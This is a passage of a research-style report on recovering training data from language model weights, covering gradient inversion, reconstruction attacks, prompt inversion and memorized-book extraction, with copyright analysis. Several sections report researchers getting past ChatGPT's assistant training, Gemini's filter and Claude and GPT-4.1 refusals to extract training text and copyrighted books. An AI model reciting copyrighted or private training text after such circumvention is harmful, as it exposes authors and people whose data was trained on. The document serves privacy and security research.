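The weights of some neural networks don't determine the individual training inputs. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Reconstruction*, studied two-layer networks at the end of a long training run. If the network is linear, its weights determine only one weighted sum of the training inputs. If each neuron squares its input, they determine only a weighted sum of products of pairs of coordinates. But if each neuron cubes its input, the weights almost always determine the individual inputs that shaped them, as long as those inputs are independent of each other and the network is wide enough. For color images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each, the proof requires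 at least 4.7 million neurons.

Training therefore doesn't always erase its data. Whether it does depends largely on how many unknown numbers there are and how many constraints the weights put on them. For a pre-training corpus, the unknowns also include the random starting weights and the order of the batches. Changing one digit of a phone number on a single web page and training again would change the weights, but so would shuffling the pages, and a thief with one set of weights couldn't tell which had happened.

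### What the sum of the gradients hides

The final weights are the starting weights plus every step that training took. With the simple gradient step from the beginning of this report, $T$ steps on batches of $B$ texts give

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 - \eta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla \ell(x_{t,i};\,\theta_{t-1})$$

where $x_{t,i}$ is the $i$-th text in batch $t$ and $\ell$ is the loss on that text. The largest K2-Horizon model took 450,000 steps and averaged over 33.6 million tokens in each. A thief has only the total. Each gradient also depends on the weights at that moment, and so on every batch that came before.

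Running training backwards would mean undoing the steps one at a time, starting with the last. If the learning rate is small enough, someone who knows the last batch can calculate the weights before that step. But the batch is what the thief is trying to find. A wrong guess also produces earlier weights from which the guessed batch would have led to the final ones, so the mistake might show up only after 450,000 such guesses, when the starting weights turned out not to look like the random numbers developers begin with.

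Saved checkpoints would make this much easier. If the K2 Team had kept a copy after every step, subtracting each copy from the next would isolate a single update, which consists of 379 billion numbers and depends on only 33.6 million tokens. The update would very likely contain enough information to identify those tokens, so the thief's remaining problem would be searching for them. However, 450,000 copies of 758 gigabytes come to about 341 petabytes, so developers keep far fewer. With one copy every 1,000 steps, each difference would combine the effects of 33.6 billion tokens. That is still fewer tokens than the model has parameters, so a set of published checkpoints could contain a good deal more information about the corpus than the final weights do. Extracting it would require separating the effects of far more tokens than the methods below have handled.

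Some evidence suggests that copies of a model from the middle of training could leak more private text than the finished model. Rashid, Dasu and colleagues found this in *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering* (2026), which studied federated learning, where several participants train a shared model without showing each other their data. A likely reason is that models gradually forget early examples that don't come up again. The researchers tested for leaks by giving the model the beginning of a sensitive text and checking whether it produced the rest, not by running training backwards.

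### One gradient from a small batch

Running a training step backwards works best in federated learning. In one version, each participant calculates a gradient from its own data and sends only the gradient to a central server. This was supposed to keep the data private.

A single neuron shows how shared gradients can reveal training data. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, sums the results and adds another number, the bias. The gradient for each weight is the input times an error signal, and the gradient for the bias is the error signal itself. If the input is (3, 1, 2) and the error signal is 0.5, the participant sends (1.5, 0.5, 1) for the weights and 0.5 for the bias. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives back (3, 1, 2) exactly.

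If the batch also contains the input (1, 5, 0), with the same error signal, the gradients add up to (2, 3, 1) for the weights and 1 for the bias. The division then gives (2, 3, 1), which is the average of the two inputs and matches neither. A network with many neurons provides many different mixtures of the inputs, so an attacker can still separate the inputs in a small batch, but this gets harder as the batch grows.

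For deeper networks, attackers search instead of dividing. They start from a made-up input $x'$, calculate its gradient and adjust $x'$ to reduce

$$\lVert \nabla \ell(x';\theta) - g \rVert^2$$

where $g$ is the gradient they intercepted. This suits images, because a pixel can become slightly brighter. A token can't become slightly more like another token, so text is harder to recover. Rashid and colleagues describe two ways around this. One attack uses the gradient of the embedding table, which in many models is nonzero only in the rows for tokens that occurred in the batch, so it gives away the list of words. Another, called LAMP, alternates between smooth adjustments and changes to whole words.

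To reconstruct training text, the attacker needs the gradient itself, computed from a small number of texts. In the more common version of federated learning, the attacker doesn't get that gradient, because participants train on several batches before sending their updated weights. This alone makes the classic attacks much less useful. A language model's final weights are the result of hundreds of thousands of batches, each so large that a list of its tokens would be close to the whole vocabulary.

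### Small classifiers trained for a very long time

In 2022 a group at the Weizmann Institute and its collaborators recovered training images from finished weights, without any gradients. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, used networks that sort images into two classes. Their method builds on an earlier theorem about what happens when training continues after the network already classifies every example correctly. The weights keep growing, but their proportions settle down, and in the limit, up to an overall scale, they satisfy

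$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

Here $\Phi$ is the network's output, $x_i$ is a training image, $y_i$ is its class (1 or −1), and $\lambda_i$ is the strength of its influence. The weights are a weighted sum of gradients at the training images, all taken at the final weights, so the equation doesn't include the intermediate states that make the sum over training steps so hard to untangle. Only images on the margin, which are the hardest for the network to classify, have a $\lambda_i$ above zero.

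This gives one equation for each parameter. A network trained on 500 small color photographs of animals and vehicles gave about 4.1 million equations, with 1.5 million unknown pixel values. The researchers started from 1,000 random candidate images and adjusted them, along with the $\lambda_i$, until the equations nearly held. Dozens of the results were noisy but unmistakable copies of training photographs. A classifier of handwritten digits gave similar results.

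The method worked under favorable conditions. The researchers trained each network for a million passes over its 500 images, until the loss was below 0.000001. They then ran the search 100 times with different settings, producing 100,000 candidates, many of them noise. To find the good ones, they compared the candidates with the real training set, which a thief wouldn't have. Adding training images made reconstruction harder, and the method mostly failed to recover images away from the margin.

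Later work has relaxed some of these conditions. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extended the method to networks with more than two classes and to other loss functions, for images no larger than 32 by 32 pixels. *ImpMIA* (2025) notes that all such attacks had been limited to simple models and at most a few thousand examples.

Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2025), in *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, worked out how large a network has to be for its training examples to be recoverable from its weights. A network can fit the labels of $n$ examples once it has about $n$ parameters, but recovering the examples takes more than $nd$ parameters, where $d$ is the number of values in each example. They tested this on 100 color photographs, which have 307,200 values in total. The reconstruction error fell only once the network had roughly that many parameters,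 and with ten times as many, they recovered all 100 photographs. The theory covers networks whose first layer is random and never trained, and the attacker has to know that layer.

The network may not need to be as wide for realistic data, which usually varies in fewer ways than it has values. In *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026) proved that if the examples lie in a space of $r$ dimensions, the necessary width depends on $r$ instead of $d$. In two-layer networks, they could estimate that space from how the first layer changed during training, so their method needs the starting weights as well as the final ones. They illustrated the effect of width with only 100 examples.

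### A solution need not be the right one

Even with enough equations, the search can end at the wrong data. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, proved that the equations Haim and colleagues used can have infinitely many solutions. If two training examples belong to the same class and activate the same neurons, some weighted average of them can replace both. Two examples on either side of a single one can also replace it. As with the fitted line, only certain totals matter, because the network behaves like a linear one as long as the same neurons stay active. If the data don't vary in every possible direction, some of the false solutions are arbitrarily far from the real data.

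Refael and colleagues also tested how much the attack depends on what the attacker already knows. Haim and colleagues had used such knowledge to start from numbers of about the right size and to penalize impossible pixel values. Refael and colleagues shifted all pixel values in a training set by an amount the attacker didn't know. With a small shift, the recovered images vaguely resembled some training images and often looked like averages of several. With a large shift, the attack failed completely. In another test, on 500 artificial examples, searches from different starting points satisfied the equations almost equally well but recovered the data with very different accuracy.

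Haim and colleagues recovered better images from networks they had trained for longer, while Refael and colleagues concluded that such networks are less vulnerable. Both can be right, because longer training makes the equations more accurate but also allows more false solutions. An attacker who knows roughly what the data look like benefits from the accuracy and can discard many of the false solutions.

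Someone attacking a language model would know that the corpus consists of text and that most text follows the rules of a language. They could use this to rule out gibberish, but not to choose between two plausible phone numbers or two names in a medical record, which are the details that would matter most to the people whose information is in the corpus.

### Why these methods don't carry over to pre-training

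The table compares the photograph classifier with the largest K2-Horizon model.

| | Classifier of 500 photographs | K2-Horizon, largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 4.1 million | 379 billion |
| Unknowns | 1.5 million pixel values | 15.1 trillion tokens |
| Parameters per unknown | 2.7 | 0.025 |
| End of training | Loss almost zero | Loss well above zero |
| Data | Smoothly adjustable | Separate tokens |

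The shortage of parameters is the most serious difference, and it is worse than the table shows. To adjust the text smoothly, an attacker would have to replace each token with the thousands of numbers in its embedding, which would multiply the number of unknowns. Olmo 3 has even fewer parameters relative to its corpus, with about 170 training tokens per parameter.

The equation for the weights doesn't hold for language models either. It describes a network that has fitted every example and then trained for much longer, whereas a language model sees most of its text once or a few times. Its loss can't fall to zero on new text, because nobody can predict every next word. A pre-trained model stops far from the state the theorem describes, so its weights still depend on the path training took.

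Other differences may matter less. The theorem requires a homogeneous network, meaning that multiplying all the weights by the same positive factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. Language models have many skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and break this rule. But Haim and colleagues also recovered images from a network that broke the rule in a different way. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends the theory beyond plain gradient descent to Adam and Muon, which developers of language models use.

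### Finding substitutes for fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning is a better target. The dataset is much smaller than the model, training often goes over it several times, and for many open-weight models the starting weights are public too. For example, anyone can download both DeepSeek-R1 and the base model DeepSeek trained it from.

*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) searches public text for passages that would have moved the model in the same direction as its actual training did. It searches existing text rather than trying to write the missing text because gradients can't adjust tokens smoothly.

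They began by subtracting the base weights $\theta_0$ from the fine-tuned weights $\theta_f$. The difference gives the direction in which fine-tuning moved the model. If $u(x)$ is the step that training on passage $x$ would cause, then

$$u(x)\cdot(\theta_f - \theta_0)$$

is large when the passage pushes the model that way. To calculate $u(x)$ for a classification task, they needed a label for each passage, and they let the fine-tuned model supply it.

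The direction of a step can change during training, so the researchers created artificial checkpoints along the straight line between the two sets of weights and calculated the steps at each one. To save computing power, they used only the model's last layer and compressed each gradient to 4,096 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the angles between gradients.

The method selects passages one at a time, each time adding the one that best improves the direction of the running total. Simply taking the highest-scoring passages worked badly because many were nearly alike. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the base model on the passages the method selected and tested it.

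They fine-tuned the original models on 10,000 examples and selected 1,000 substitutes. AG News contains news stories labelled by four topics, DBPedia contains factual articles in 14 categories, and IMDB contains film reviews labelled positive or negative. The last two rows use web passages from MSMARCO and give the perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the loss in bits per token, so lower is better.

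| Test | Random passages | Selected passages | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, accuracy | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBPedia, accuracy | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB, accuracy | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| MSMARCO, 3-billion-parameter Llama | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| MSMARCO, 1-billion-parameter Llama | 4.15 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

The random passages also had labels from the fine-tuned model, so the improvement in accuracy comes from the selection. Selection closed almost two-thirds of the gap between random passages and the real data on AG News, but only a third on IMDB. For the smaller Llama model, the much simpler method of choosing the passages with the lowest perplexity did nearly as well, at 2.63. The results also slightly overstate what a thief could achieve, because the researchers used a validation set, which a thief wouldn't have, to decide which version of each retrained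 model to report.

The selected text was barely closer to the original than random text was. On AG News, selection raised the share of vocabulary in common from 82 to 85 percent and lowered a measure of distance in meaning from 1.11 to 1.07. In a separate check, replacing all the selected examples with real training examples lowered that distance to 0.685. In the MSMARCO tests, selection hardly changed the distance. So the method finds text that trains a similar model, but not necessarily the text the developer used. As with the line through three points, many datasets lead to about the same result, and the search returns one of them.

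This kind of search can also only return text from the pool it starts with. When Morris and colleagues added real fine-tuning examples to the pool, the selection came closer to the original data as the share of real examples grew. They suggest that an attacker could locate training data that had already leaked elsewhere. That is plausible, but a random selection from the same pool would also have contained more real examples as their share grew. The kind of text in the pool matters a lot. Accuracy in imitating the news classifier was 36 percent with a pool of Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, 55 percent with IMDB reviews and 79 percent with Wikipedia passages.

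Substitutes might be good enough for a competitor, though training on the stolen model's own answers would often be easier. The method poses little threat to someone whose emails a company used for fine-tuning, unless the emails are already public. Related work tries to recover less than the text itself. *WARP* (2026), for instance, estimates from a fine-tuned model's weights how much of each kind of data went into it.

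### Recovering a prompt is a different problem

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (October 2025) proved that a language model almost never loses any information about its prompt. The title of their paper, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, seems to contradict the points above, but the proof does not cover the training corpus.

As a model reads a prompt, it calculates a list of numbers, called the hidden state, at every token. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that for a standard model with random starting weights, the chance that two different prompts give the same final hidden state is zero, and that ordinary training doesn't change this. They then made billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same final hidden state.

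They also wrote a program, SipIt, that recovers the prompt from the hidden states. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so the program tries tokens from the vocabulary until one reproduces that state. It keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position. With a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, a prompt of 100 tokens takes at most about 25 million trials, compared with up to $250{,}624^{100}$ trials for guessing the whole prompt at once.

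SipIt uses the weights to decode hidden states, so someone who stole only the weights would have nothing to decode. A prompt also produces thousands of hidden-state numbers for every token, while K2-Horizon has only one parameter for every 40 tokens of its pre-training data. Part of the proof concerns training and implies that a gradient step is almost always reversible, at least locally, but reversing it requires the batch of training data, which the thief doesn't have.

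The result also seems to conflict with Conklin and colleagues' finding that a model's internal representations lose details of what it has read. Both can be true if the details survive only as tiny differences between numbers. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, and rounding could in principle make two states identical.

The practical risk is to a model's users. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that companies sometimes send hidden states between machines, believing that nobody could read the text from them. Servers also store intermediate results to save work, as DeepSeek does. Anyone can get the weights of an open-weight model, so a leak of these states or results could expose what users typed.

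## How much training text can a model be made to reproduce?

If a language model has memorized a passage from its training text, someone who supplies the beginning can often get it to write the rest. Researchers have recovered nearly all of a 304-page novel this way. The method doesn't require running training backwards, and it has recovered far more text than any attempt to do that. But researchers have recovered only a small share of a whole corpus, from far below 1 percent to about 3 percent, depending on the model, the text and the test.

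### The 50-token test

The standard test uses 100 tokens of a training text, or about 75 words. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens and checks whether it produces the next 50. In the greedy version, the model picks the most probable token at every step, and the passage counts as memorized only if all 50 tokens match.

The greedy version misses some memorized text. Suppose a model gives every correct token in a passage a probability of 100 percent except one, which gets 45 percent while a wrong token gets 46 percent. The greedy version always picks the wrong token, so it never reproduces the passage. But chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a user would get the exact passage in about 45 of every 100 attempts.

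The probabilistic version calculates that chance by multiplying the probabilities of the 50 tokens:

$$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100} p(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

The tester doesn't have to generate anything. Running the 100 tokens through the model once gives all 50 probabilities. Because they multiply, small differences add up quickly:

| Average probability per token | Probability of all 50 tokens | Attempts needed on average |
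|---|---|---|
| 15% (ordinary text at 2.7 bits per token) | about $2 \times 10^{-41}$ | about $4 \times 10^{40}$ |
| 90% | 0.5% | 194 |
| 95% | 7.7% | 13 |
| 99% | 61% | fewer than 2 |

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) counts a passage as extractable if the model has at least a 0.1 percent chance of producing its last 50 tokens when given the text before them. This requires an average probability of about 87 percent per token. Arithmetic coding with the model's probabilities can store those 50 tokens in at most 10 bits, compared with about 135 for ordinary text, so the model must already hold nearly all the information in them.

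Requiring an exact match still excludes some copies, such as a novel reproduced with different spacing around the dashes. To include near copies, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, add up the probabilities of all continuations within five edits of the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the original LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters gave the exact text a probability of 14.3 percent. The greedy test failed on this passage because a slightly different wording was a little more likely. Including near copies raised the total probability to at least 71.6 percent.

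A passage has too many near copies to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion sequences differ from a given 50-token passage in at most two places. Sampling text from the model and counting the near copies instead could take about 100,000 attempts per passage.

The researchers instead adapted beam search, which builds several continuations at once and keeps only the most probable. At each position, their program extended 20 candidates by each of the model's 40 most likely next tokens, then kept the best 20 results. It ended with up to 800 complete continuations. Adding the probabilities of those within five edits gives a minimum for the true total, using about as much computation as 20 ordinary attempts.

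The search rarely misses a well-memorized passage. Any token other than the model's first choice has a probability of at most one half, so ten such tokens would bring the probability of the whole continuation below the 0.1 percent threshold. A 50-token continuation above the threshold therefore contains at most nine of them.

How much a model is found to have memorized depends heavily on the test. The table shows the share of 10,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B's training data that the model had memorized under each definition.

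| | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probabilistic | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The last figure is about four times the first, for the same model and the same passages. Extraction rates from different studies can therefore be compared only if the studies used the same test.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) described the first large attempt, on GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. The researchers prompted the model with snippets of web pages, searched Google for its output, and confirmed about 600 memorized passages. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) put these passages at roughly 0.00001 percent of the training data. The share was so low partly because people had to check every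 candidate by hand.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models reproduce more of their training data when they are larger, when the text occurs more often in the data, or when the prompt is longer. In studies that prompted models with about 50 tokens from real training passages, many models could complete roughly 1 percent of the passages.

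A researcher who has the training data can use it to prompt the model and to check the answers, but a thief with only the weights can do neither. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know which of these two disadvantages explained the gap between 0.00001 percent and 1 percent. They prompted nine open models with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens from each, and searched the models' public training data for matches of at least 50 tokens.

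Between 0.16 and 1.4 percent of the models' output was memorized text. Each model produced between about 365,000 and 2.9 million different 50-token strings from its training data. Earlier attacks had probably recovered plenty of training text too, but the attackers couldn't tell which parts of the output were memorized. Nasr and colleagues also got past the training that makes ChatGPT answer like an assistant and recovered more than 10,000 passages of its training data for about $200.

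### Famous books in open-weight models

An average of 1 percent can include a few texts that a model has memorized almost completely. In a 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues looked for such texts by testing 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, the pirated collection that Anthropic also downloaded. They chose half the books at random, and the other half included bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

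The researchers ran the probabilistic test along the whole length of each book, moving forward ten characters at a time, which meant about 27,000 tests for *The Great Gatsby*. They then calculated each book's coverage, the share of its characters that fall within at least one extractable 50-token stretch. Most books had coverage below 2 percent, even in Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorized the most. But in that model, coverage of the first Harry Potter book reached 96.3 percent, and George Orwell's *1984* was also extractable from beginning to end.

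The next table uses a higher threshold, so only more reliable extraction counts. It compares the Harry Potter book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, a plaintiff in the lawsuit against Meta. All three models had trained on Books3.

| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
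| | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| LLaMA 65B | Harry Potter | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Models of similar size can also differ greatly on the same book. Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, one of the books chosen at random, had a coverage of 49.1 percent in Llama 3.1 70B but only 5.8 percent in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9 percent in an early DeepSeek model with 67 billion parameters. Meta may have trained on more copies of the book. The other two models may also not have been trained on the full text and may have learned the passages they reproduce from quotations.

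High coverage doesn't mean that a model will reproduce a whole book from its opening, because the tester has to keep supplying passages of the original. The researchers tested this separately with the Harry Potter book. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the words "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it keep writing from its own output. The only other help it received was the chapter headings, which the program inserted. The model wrote out nearly the entire book. The result scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and most of the differences were in spacing, capital letters and the marking of italics. The researchers describe this as an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested.

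### Famous books in commercial chatbots

The models in those tests continue whatever text they receive. Commercial chatbots have extra training, and often filters, to stop them from reciting copyrighted works. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested how well these safeguards worked in four commercial models in August and September 2025.

The researchers tried 13 books. Eleven were under copyright in the United States, including two Harry Potter novels, *The Hobbit*, *Beloved* and *The Hunger Games*. The other two, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, were in the public domain. The researchers mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized well, so the results aren't representative of books in general. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and then kept asking for more without supplying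 any more of the text.

The output's score is its near-verbatim recall, the share of the book that comes back in long, nearly exact passages. A program finds stretches of words that match the book in the right order, joins those separated by only a few words, and then discards any passage shorter than 100 words. If the remaining passages contained 60,000 words of an 80,000-word book, the recall would be 75 percent. The measure probably misses some memorized text, such as passages the model produces in the wrong order, but it is unlikely to count chance resemblances.

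Two of the models complied with a direct request. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8 percent of the first Harry Potter book, and Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, reproduced 70.3 percent. The request alone wasn't quite enough for Gemini, because a filter against reciting copyrighted text interrupted early attempts until the researchers adjusted their settings. Gemini's longest nearly exact passage was 9,070 words. The extraction cost $2.44 with Gemini and $8.16 with Grok. The other two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, refused at first. Once the researchers got past the refusals, Claude reproduced 95.8 percent of the same book and GPT-4.1 reproduced 4.0 percent.

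As a control, the researchers used *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs. None of the models could continue even its opening. They also all failed with *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance that is in Books3.

Most of the other attempts recovered 10 percent of a book or less, but that can still be a lot of text. The 1.3 percent of *A Game of Thrones* recovered from Grok was about 3,700 words. When the models' output departed from a book's wording, it often kept the plot, themes and characters, which fits Chiang's picture of a blurry copy.

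Each figure comes from the best single run for that model, and the settings differed between models, so the figures don't show which model has memorized the most. A low figure may mean only that the chatbot refused to continue. Someone with stolen weights could run the model without the company's filters and might recover more text than a customer could. The tests also don't show how newer models from the same companies behave.

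### What predicts memorization

Repetition in the training data is the best-established cause of memorization. According to *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, models trained on data with duplicates generated ten times as much memorized text as models whose developers had removed exact and near copies. Memorization rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies of a text to 100 has about the same effect as going from 100 to 1,000. The effect also appears within a single book. The seven largest models that Cooper and colleagues tested, which came from several companies, had all memorized the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. Both parts contain famous lines that many websites quote.

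But repetition doesn't always lead to memorization. The developers of the open model family Apertus inserted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books, into their training data between 1 and 128 times each. They trained with goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the loss so that the model isn't trained to predict a passage in full. *Apertus* (2025) reports that neither the 8-billion- nor the 70-billion-parameter model reproduced the passages any better than text it had never seen, even after a prompt of up to 5,000 tokens. This suggests that developers can prevent much exact recall if they plan for it before training. But the test stopped at 128 copies, and training data may contain many more copies of a popular novel.

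The size of the model matters nearly as much. In the 2026 study by Cooper and colleagues, 240 passages from *The Great Gatsby* could be extracted from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, 535 from the 13-billion-parameter version, and 4,324 from the 70-billion-parameter version, 18 times as many as from the smallest. Larger models also reproduced more passages with slight changes, so tests that accept only exact matches underestimate reproduction most in those models.

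Model size doesn't fully explain how much a model memorizes. Newer Llama models generally memorized more of particular books than older ones of about the same size. For *Sandman Slim*, at the 50 percent threshold, the small Pythia model had higher coverage than Llama 3.1 70B, although both figures are tiny. According to the survey, models whose tokenizers have larger vocabularies also memorized more.

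Longer prompts extract more of the text a model has memorized. About 12.5 percent of *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with 50 tokens of context, and nearly 80 percent with 800 tokens. The gains shrank as the prompts got longer, and some passages were never extracted. Long prompts are more useful to a publisher trying to prove that a model memorized a book than to a thief trying to read it, because only someone who already has the book can supply 800 tokens of it.

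Chatbots often see other material before a user's text, such as documents from a web search. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, tested whether this stops a model from reciting its training text. They prompted three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with 50,000 random web passages, placing either a related or an unrelated document before the prompt. The added document mostly affected passages near the threshold for extraction, and it made more of them unrecoverable than it made recoverable. Passages that a model had memorized well could usually still be extracted. The added document made less difference when prompts were longer.

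### Early text, late text and text seen once

Researchers disagree about whether a model forgets text from early in training. In the Apertus experiment, the model seemed to memorize passages from the first 9 trillion tokens slightly better than those from the next 3 trillion, though recall was so low for both that the difference may mean little. The survey lists the timing of repeated text as an open question.

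In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) tracked how closely two open models, Pythia 1B and Amber 7B, reproduced individual texts over the course of training. They selected texts that occurred only once and, to exclude simple patterns, that ordinary file compression could shrink by no more than a fifth. At a series of checkpoints, they gave the model 32 tokens of a text and counted the edits needed to turn its output into the next 64 tokens.

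The models never memorized the vast majority of these texts. When they did memorize one, their recall of it rose and fell from one checkpoint to the next, with no overall trend. Some texts that Pythia could not reproduce after 10,000 steps were largely recoverable after 19,000, although the model had not seen them again. Adding a little random noise to the weights could also make such texts recoverable. So a private document may still be in the weights even if the finished model fails to reproduce it.

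Some of these texts may not have been unique, though. The researchers removed any text that shared a run of 30 or more tokens with another. Their examples include a website disclaimer and an automatic message from a help channel for the Ubuntu operating system. Such texts often exist in many slightly different versions, which a search for exact matches would miss.

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, offer an explanation for why a model can retain a rare text without further training on it. They compared passages that Pythia models had memorized after at most five occurrences with passages memorized after more than five. For each passage, they calculated how training on it would change the weights, and whether training on other text pushed the weights in the same or the opposite direction.

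Training on the other text tended to undo what the model had learned from the frequent passages, so it kept losing them and needed the repetitions to relearn them. The other text had almost no effect on the rare passages on average, so nothing overwrote them. The evidence is thin because each group had only 32 passages, and the researchers had to simulate the weight changes because the original ones were not available.

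They also found that Pythia 1B was already better at predicting the memorized passages than similar ones within the first 1 percent of training. They take this as a sign that much memorization happens early, which is plausible for the frequent passages. But a passage that occurs five times at random points in training has only about a 5 percent chance of appearing in the first 1 percent. The early advantage of the rare passages therefore can't come mainly from the model having seen them. Those passages were probably easier to predict from the start, perhaps because they resembled other text.

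### How much of a corpus has come out

Researchers have had less success extracting whole corpora than Harry Potter. The table gives the share of a larger body of training text that they recovered.

| Model | Text | What the researchers supplied | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Its training data | Snippets of web pages | 0.00001% |
| GPT-Neo 6B | The Pile | Five-token snippets of Wikipedia | At most about 0.5% |
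| Llama 3.1 70B | Random passages from Books3 | The preceding 50 tokens | About 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B | Wikipedia | The preceding 50 tokens | 0.61% to 2.57% |

The second row is an estimate from the longest run by Nasr and colleagues, who extracted more than 30 million different 50-token strings from GPT-Neo 6B. If none overlapped, these would total 1.5 billion tokens, or 0.5 percent of the 300 billion tokens that Pythia trained on from the same corpus. The true share is probably much lower because the strings do overlap, and a 60-token passage contains eleven 50-token strings.

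To get that much, Nasr and colleagues had to generate about 500 billion tokens, more than Pythia was trained on. In their shorter run, only about 0.2 percent of GPT-Neo's output was memorized text. They could identify the memorized text because they had the corpus. A thief would have had to find it among hundreds of billions of tokens of other output without the corpus to check against.

None of these attempts recovered everything a model had memorized. From the first billion tokens, Nasr and colleagues had estimated that GPT-Neo would yield at least 3.6 million different strings, and the longer run produced more than eight times as many. Better prompts or looser matching would recover more. Still, the results for Llama are about what the size of the weights would suggest. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model can hold about 0.6 percent of the information in 15 trillion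 tokens. The match with the Books3 figure is partly a coincidence, because one figure counts passages above a threshold and the other counts bits. But there is no sign so far that better prompts would recover a large part of a corpus.

Outsiders can't calculate what share of the training text has been recovered from a closed commercial model, because they don't know how large its corpus is or what it contains. The 10,000 passages recovered from ChatGPT were certainly a very small part of its training data.

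The easiest passages to extract are usually those with the most copies in the training data, which a thief could get from the web with less effort. To someone looking for licensed books, commissioned training examples or private records in stolen weights, the small share of rare texts that the model retains matters more than how much of Harry Potter it can reproduce.

### Do the weights contain copies?

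Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B wrote out a whole Harry Potter novel from a few words of it. The rest of the text can only have come from the weights, yet the same weights contain hardly any of *Sandman Slim*. These results support their argument that both sides in the copyright lawsuits oversimplify. The companies say that their models hold only "statistical correlations" and no copies of anybody's work, while the authors suing them describe the models as giant copying machines.

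A model's weights could contain a copy of a novel even though, as a developer might reply, nobody can read a novel in a list of numbers. A compressed file is also unreadable without the right program. Whether a model contains a copy depends on the model and the book, as the uneven compression of training text would suggest.

Memorization varies from book to book, which makes it harder for authors to sue as a group. Members of a class action have to share legal and factual questions, and a model may have memorized one member's novel but not another's. The amount memorized can differ even between two books by the same author.

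American courts have not had to rule on a case like Llama's reproduction of Harry Potter. By the time of Ahmed and colleagues' study, two courts had decided lawsuits over language models, Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta. Both held that training can be fair use, within limits, and both noted that the plaintiffs had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. Cooper and colleagues add that courts have so far been unreceptive to the argument that a model is itself a work derived from its training data.

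If a court accepted that argument, developers of open-weight models would face the greatest legal risk. Users downloaded Llama 3.1 70B about 105,000 times in May 2025, and each download could count as distributing a copy of every book the model has memorized. American law allows a court to order the destruction of infringing copies, which could include the model. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers and blocks the model from reciting memorized text would have a better claim to fair use, since it would not be distributing the copy. Cooper and colleagues see no good policy reason to treat open models more harshly, but they think lawmakers may be less inclined to protect developers who knowingly encouraged memorization, for example by duplicating particular books.

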